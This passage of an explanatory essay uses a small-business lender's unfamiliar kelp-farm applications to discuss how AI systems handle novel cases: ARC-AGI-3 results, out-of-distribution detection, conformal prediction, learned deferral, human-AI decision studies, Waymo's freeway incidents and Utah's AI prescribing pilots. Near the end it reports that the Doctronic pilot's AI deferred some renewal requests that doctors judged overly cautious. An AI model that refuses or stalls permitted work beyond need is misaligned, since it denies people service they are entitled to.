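Like First Proof's secret problems, these had no known solution that a model could copy. People had also stated exactly what would count as success before the search began, and a program could detect it immediately, which is true of few business decisions. According to Faisal, the Foundation likewise says AI can work exhaustively through open problems "once they are formalised". Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, is meant to require new ideas instead of known ones.

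### Surprises that nobody put in the rules

*Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning neglects a different kind of novelty: unknown unknowns, or uncertainty in Knight's sense. The paper mainly criticises reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed set of possible situations, actions and rewards. Training maximises the average reward under those assumptions, so it does little to prepare the system for events that the designers left out.

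They contrast this with biological evolution, which keeps producing varied organisms and exposing them to whatever happens, without any forecast of the future. The survivors descend from many generations that survived surprises, and some can cope with conditions none of their ancestors met, as invasive species do. People who learned to drive in the United States can usually manage on British roads, but a self-driving system trained only on American roads probably could not.

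High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't refute this argument, because each game has only a few permitted actions and a definite way to win, even though its rules are hidden from the player. No game adds new actions or changes the goal partway through. The kelp farm, however, could face a parasite that nobody has described or a court ruling that voids its carbon credits.

The invasive species example also makes evolution look more successful than it is, because a species is called invasive only after it has survived a move. The example leaves out all the species that died in their new surroundings. Evolution continues despite these failures because it involves a vast number of trials and doesn't depend on the survival of any particular organism. A lender has only one balance sheet, but it can apply part of the idea by spreading small loans over very different kinds of business, so that a single surprise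 won't ruin it. The argument doesn't rule out using a learned model to help choose that spread, and a loan officer can't list the risks nobody has foreseen either.

### From games to loans

ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to slow decisions than most tests of AI because it counts trials and ignores thinking time. If a lender runs rounds of trial loans one after another and each takes two years, a system that needs five rounds instead of ten would save ten years. GPT-6 Astra didn't win by making a million quick attempts, an approach that would be no help to that lender.

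Other features make the games much easier to learn from than lending. A key that moves a block to the left will do the same next time in the same position, so a single press can show what it does. A single loan shows very little, because the result depends partly on chance, which even a clever system couldn't remove by reasoning. By the rule of thumb for website tests, a lender would need about 300 loans of each kind to tell a default rate of 5% from one of 10%.

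The games also show immediately when a player has won a level. A bad move wastes a few actions, and the player can usually undo it or restart the level. The games therefore do little to reward caution, so a perfect score is no evidence that a system trained or tested on them would avoid making a loan large enough to bankrupt the lender.

Trial and error is harder in a laboratory than in a game, but easier than in lending. Suppose a robot can mix a batch of chemicals and measure the result overnight. A model that chose each day's batch could go through several hundred rounds a year, compared with five a decade for the lender. Measurements would contain errors and failures would waste materials, but the laboratory could usually start again the next day. Skill at choosing informative trials should therefore be useful sooner in a laboratory than in lending, provided the system is kept from making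 dangerous mixtures.

There is some direct evidence that success in the games carries over only partly. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on a test of multistep business tasks involving several applications, according to OpenAI figures reported by Live Science. It scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness, but both models scored 61 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The index covers many abilities besides exploration, so it could miss an improvement in that one. But if learning by trial and error had improved as much in general as it did in these games, a broad measure would probably show some sign of it.

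Similarly, Kamradt calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that it amounts to general intelligence. The Foundation's organisers note that closed, predictable puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity. On the day the model came out, Marcus guessed that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks and perform best where a program can verify the answer. The results so far fit that guess.

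A lender could test such a system cheaply before trusting it with money. It could build a simulated loan book in which repayments are partly random, some losses are permanent and the rules occasionally change, then compare the system with its loan officers on the same number of loans. Good results would show that the system can learn under those conditions, but only making real loans would show whether the simulation resembles real kelp farms.

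## Recognising unfamiliar cases and passing them to a person

A model that judges loan applications from bakeries well may judge those from kelp farms badly, so the lender has to decide for each application whether to use the model's answer. Under a deferral rule, the model passes some cases to a person instead of deciding them. If the rule works, the lender saves time on bakeries and avoids the model's mistakes on kelp farms. But the model saves no time if a loan officer has to study each application to find out whether the model can handle it.

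### Missed cases look like saved time

Suppose the desk receives 100 applications a week for small loans. The officer needs 5 minutes for each of the 80 familiar ones and 30 minutes for each of the 20 unfamiliar ones, or 1,000 minutes in total. With a model, she spends one minute on every application, reading either its answer or a notice that it is deferring. She accepts the answers and works through the deferred applications herself. Her total is then

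100 + 30*U* + 5*F* minutes,

where *U* is the number of unfamiliar applications the model defers and *F* the number of familiar ones. If it defers exactly the 20 unfamiliar ones, she works 700 minutes. If it misses five of them and she accepts its answers, she works 550. The worse detector looks faster by 150 minutes.

At £40 an hour, those 150 minutes are worth £100, so one extra £6,000 default among the missed applications every 60 weeks cancels the saving. Unnecessary deferrals increase the officer's hours immediately. If the model also defers 16 bakeries, her total rises to 780 minutes, and if it defers everything, she works 1,100 minutes, more than without a model. A manager who watches only the hours will therefore want fewer deferrals, whether or not they are needed.

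The lender can count the misses only if the officer works through some accepted applications as if there were no model. If she checked a random tenth of them, she would spend about 55 minutes a week and find one missed application roughly every two weeks.

Better detection can't make the desk much faster than this. The unfamiliar applications take 600 of the 1,000 minutes, so by Amdahl's law the desk could become at most 1.67 times as fast without spending less time on them.

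### Confidence thresholds

The simplest rule is to pass a case to a person whenever the model's prediction is uncertain. The lender might automatically approve firms whose predicted chance of default is below 5%, refuse those above 40% and pass the rest to a person. This assumes that the predicted probabilities are accurate and that the model's predictions will be uncertain for firms unlike its training examples.

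The second assumption often fails. Suppose a model puts the odds of default at 1 to 9 for a firm with a turnover of £1 million, and halves the odds for every further million. If a firm with a turnover of £11 million applies for a loan, its odds of default come to 1 to 9,216. The model rates repayment as almost certain, although the lender has never dealt with a firm anywhere near that size.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that adjusting the threshold won't fix this, because being unsure which known label fits is different from being unsure whether any does. A program trained to tell cars from trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence if the dog shares the features it uses. A threshold also passes ordinary cases to a person when they are hard to call, such as a bakery with an even chance of survival. Simple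 thresholds are still among the best methods on standard tests, so more elaborate scores haven't solved the problem.

### Detectors of unusual inputs

Other detectors use a case's distance from the training examples rather than the model's confidence. They usually measure this distance using the numbers that the model computes internally to represent each case. This approach relies on those numbers reflecting whatever makes a case unusual. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When they used such a detector to pick out dogs, it scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

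Larger image models had a related problem. Using only the most informative of their internal numbers raised the detector's score by more than ten percentage points on average. But the researchers needed examples of the unusual pictures to find those numbers, and the numbers that worked best for one collection made the detector worse on others. A lender with some kelp farms on file could build a good detector of kelp farms, but it wouldn't know which numbers to use for the next unfamiliar case.

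Theorists have studied when it is possible to learn to detect unfamiliar cases from familiar ones alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that it is impossible in several settings, but notes that some of the proofs' conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows which further assumptions make it possible.

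Detection is learnable if every unfamiliar case is more than some known distance *τ* from every familiar one. The lender can then accept only applications within *τ* of a past one, so it never accepts an unfamiliar case. Its only errors are false alarms, when a familiar firm applies but no past file is within *τ*. Knowing only that no case can be both familiar and unfamiliar isn't enough, because unfamiliar firms might still lie in the gaps between the lender's files, however many it has.

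A short calculation gives an idea of how many files this takes. Divide the region of familiar cases into *k* cells, each no wider than *τ*. A familiar application can raise a false alarm only if its cell contains none of the *M* past files. For a cell that receives a share *p* of applications, the chance that a new one lands there and all the old ones missed it is *p*(1 − *p*)^*M*, which is never more than 1/(2.718*M*). Adding up the cells,

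average share of false alarms ≤ *k*/(2.718*M*).

With 100 cells and 10,000 files, the bound is below 0.4%. But if an application contains ten measurements and each has to be divided into five ranges, there are nearly ten million cells, and the bound is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If nobody knows how large the familiar region is, a large enough number of files will still work, but nobody can say in advance what that number is. Garov and Chaudhuri treat this as a separate, weaker kind of learnability.

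The gap *τ* is an assumption that the lender can't confirm from its files. The gap also disappears if the application form leaves out whatever distinguishes a kelp farm from a bakery.

### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to any model, however poor. The lender sets aside 999 finished loans that it didn't use to fit the model. It scores each loan as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, then finds the 900th-smallest score. For a new application, the program scores each possible outcome in the same way and lists those that score no higher than this threshold. The list may contain "repays", "defaults" or both, and the lender can pass applications with both to a person.

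If the new loan comes from the same source as the 999, its surprise value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the list contains the true outcome. This holds for any model and any data distribution.

The guarantee covers only the average over all applications, so the error rate can be higher for some groups of them. A list with both outcomes can't be wrong. If half the applications get such a list, all the errors fall on the other half, where the error rate could be 20% when the overall rate is 10%. The errors may also fall mainly on unfamiliar firms. If one application in five comes from an unfamiliar firm, lists that are right for 98% of familiar firms and 58% of unfamiliar ones are right 90% of the time overall.

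The proof fails under a distribution shift because the new loan is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If half the applications become unfamiliar, the same lists are right only 78% of the time. When only the mix of firms has changed, statisticians can repair the guarantee by giving more weight to old loans of the kinds that have become more common. The lender can't do this for kelp farms because it has no old loans to them. After a concept shift, when the same kind of firm starts to default more often, the lender would need recent outcomes to recalculate the cut-off.

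### Learned deferral

Developers can also train a model to defer by adding "pass this on" to its possible answers. Training penalises wrong answers and applies a fixed penalty to each deferral, so the model learns to defer where it would probably be wrong. This assumes that the training examples include the kinds of case that will need deferring, and that the person who receives those cases reliably handles them better than the model.

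*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two such systems with five that defer whenever an estimate of the model's uncertainty is too high. The task was to spot glaucoma, an eye disease, in 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed it. If a system defers the right images, its accuracy on the rest should rise.

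Even on ordinary images, the learned systems stopped choosing the right images to defer once they deferred more than roughly 15% or 40% of them, depending on the system. One had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have got them right. Three of the five uncertainty methods improved steadily as they deferred more images. When the researchers added visual noise, only two of the five still worked as intended, and one of those gave such tiny uncertainty values that a clinic would struggle to set a threshold.

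The researchers also tried photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. None of the models could classify these acceptably, so the researchers didn't test deferral on them. The change of camera was more realistic than adding artificial noise to familiar pictures, and it harmed performance more. Tests that use artificial noise may therefore understate how badly models do on unfamiliar images, though this evidence covers only one kind of image and two learned systems.

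Recent systems do not assume that the expert is reliable. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that most earlier systems treat a person's accuracy as fixed, although people get tired. Their system uses the expert's recent results to decide whether to defer, and it did better than earlier methods at classifying images, diagnosing disease and recognising hate speech. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a rule that keeps learning as cases arrive. On blurry, noisy pictures, it was more accurate than a rule that defers to a randomly chosen expert whenever the model's confidence is below 50%, partly because it learned whom to ask. Both approaches depend on finding out soon whether a decision was right, but a lender may have to wait two years to find out.

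### How people treat advice on unfamiliar cases

When a detector misses an unfamiliar case, only the person reading the model's answer can still catch a mistake. In 2021 Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan tested how well people do this by having them predict whether defendants would reoffend and guess professions from short biographies. Some examples resembled the model's training data and others didn't. People with the model's advice tended to do worse than the model alone on familiar examples. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar ones, where the model was less accurate, but people still didn't reliably beat it. Interactive explanations made the advice seem more useful but didn't improve decisions much.

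A 2023 trial tested how GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, affected the work of 758 management consultants. The researchers described the model's abilities as a "jagged frontier" because it can do some tasks but not others that look equally hard to a person. On tasks within its abilities, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business case chosen to be beyond its abilities, about 84% of consultants without GPT-4 found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who had it.

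That case was difficult for the model but not necessarily out-of-distribution, and newer models may well solve it. The trial is still relevant to the loan desk because the consultants could not reliably tell which kind of task they faced. A loan officer who reads a fluent credit memo about a kelp farm has the same difficulty.

### Independent judgments

One remedy is to have the person decide before seeing the model's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a scheme in which a person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this using ten existing data sets of over 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest, and compared it with giving people the model's advice.

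The scheme was more accurate than advice in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who received advice kept their own first answer too often. When the model disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker chose the model's answer 71% of the time.

The result reversed when the model was wrong. People with advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of disagreements, while tie-breakers rejected the model's answer in 47%. Across all the cases the model got wrong, the scheme was about 12 points less accurate than advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. It was more accurate overall because the model was right 77% of the time.

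The formula that Berger and colleagues give for the scheme makes it possible to work out when it helps. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *m* the accuracy of the model, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The final answer is right if both of the first two are right, or if one of them is and the tie-breaker agrees:

accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

Subtracting *h*, the accuracy of one person alone, leaves *h*(1 − *h*)(2*m* − 1), so the scheme beats a single person exactly when the model is right more than half the time. If people judge 70% of firms correctly and the model 80%, the scheme judges 82.6% correctly. If the model judges only 40% of unfamiliar firms correctly, the scheme's accuracy on them drops to 65.8%, and the officer would do better without the scheme.

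Berger and colleagues didn't separate familiar from unfamiliar cases, so their data can't show how often this happens. People and models also tended to get the same cases wrong, which the formula doesn't account for. When the same healthy-looking accounts mislead both the person and the model, the two agree, so nobody consults a second person.

The scheme also takes time, because a person has to judge every case and between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the data set, needed a tie-breaker. At the loan desk, a typical disagreement rate of one in three would turn 1,000 minutes of work into roughly 1,330. The scheme saves time only where two people already judge every case. A lender with one officer per application would make better decisions but spend more time on them.

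### When every car asks at once

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has had both kinds of detection error on public roads. In December 2025 a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams, and the company eventually suspended the service.

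The cars had recognised an unusual situation, but the remote workers lacked the capacity to answer them. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote workers who handle each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because some cars have to move before others can.

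Deferral rules usually treat cases as if they arrived independently, but a distribution shift makes many cases unfamiliar at the same time. Suppose a remote team can answer 100 requests an hour and normally gets 80. If 500 arrive in one hour, 400 are left waiting. Once requests return to normal, the team clears only 20 of the backlog an hour, so catching up takes 20 hours. The same can happen at the loan desk. If a new subsidy for sea farming raises the number of unfamiliar applications from 20 in 100 to 60, the officer's work rises from 700 minutes to 1,900, even with a perfect detector.

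Waymo's remedy was to send its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark traffic signals more decisively. That turns an unusual situation into a known one, which is better than hiring enough staff for the worst day of the year. But it removes a human check, so it is safe only if the cars correctly identify which dark signals are simple.

### Construction zones on the freeway

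The opposite failure occurred in November 2026. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere.

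According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. The November incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections. A car that doesn't recognise a closure won't stop and request help because of it, so a larger remote team would not have prevented these incidents.

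Waymo's overall safety record is good. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) cites the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and a Los Angeles Times analysis found that its crash rate per mile is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone.

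A low overall crash rate doesn't rule out a serious hazard. If one mile in 10,000 ran through a closed work zone, and crashes were 100 times as likely there as elsewhere, the overall crash rate would rise by only 1%, even though the people working in those zones would be in danger. The regulator's decision also has a downside, because some passengers may now travel with human drivers, who crash more often on average.

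The ban is a crude deferral rule. It excludes a whole class of roads on which closures had caused trouble, instead of relying on the cars to recognise a closure. A written limit like this works even if the detector is poor, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of. The cars still drive on city streets, which also have construction zones.

### Prescriptions with less and less review

Utah is testing deferral in medicine and reducing supervision in steps. In October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began offering an app that assesses acne from facial photographs and a medical questionnaire, then writes a prescription. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the app is open only to adults with mild to moderate acne, prescribes no oral drugs and refers cases outside its criteria to a doctor. These written limits exclude most unfamiliar cases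 before any detector has to identify them.

According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), doctors check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, they check them afterwards, once a week. In the final stage, they check at least 10% once a month. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) that the company may move to the next stage only if doctors agree with at least 95% of the prescriptions and the app has missed no "hard stops", meaning patients who must not get the drug.

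The second condition is important because an app could meet the first and still fail on unusual patients. If fewer than 5% of patients are unusual, the app could be wrong about every one of them and still reach 95% agreement. But 100 patients are too few to test the second condition well. If ten of them should be stopped, an app that misses 26% of such patients would still have about a 5% chance of catching all ten, so a perfect result would not rule out a high miss rate.

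The later spot checks will be slow to find rare mistakes. If one prescription in a month contains a serious error, a 10% check has a one in ten chance of including it. That may be acceptable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be less acceptable for stronger drugs. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standard for practising alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to exclude its liability for harm from the app's output, which gives the company a reason to be cautious.

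In an older pilot in Utah, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to assess requests to renew existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The doctors considered 31% of those deferrals, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. The state called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

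When the AI recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time and wanted more information the rest of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from differences between doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that either the first doctor or a second one approved the renewal in 97% of cases, although giving each request two chances of approval raises the figure.

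These results don't yet show much about whether the AI speeds up decisions. According to the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request in this first phase, so the AI didn't replace any approvals. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent evaluation. The doctors also relied on information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask a patient about something unusual, the doctor reviewing the case might not have known anything was missing.
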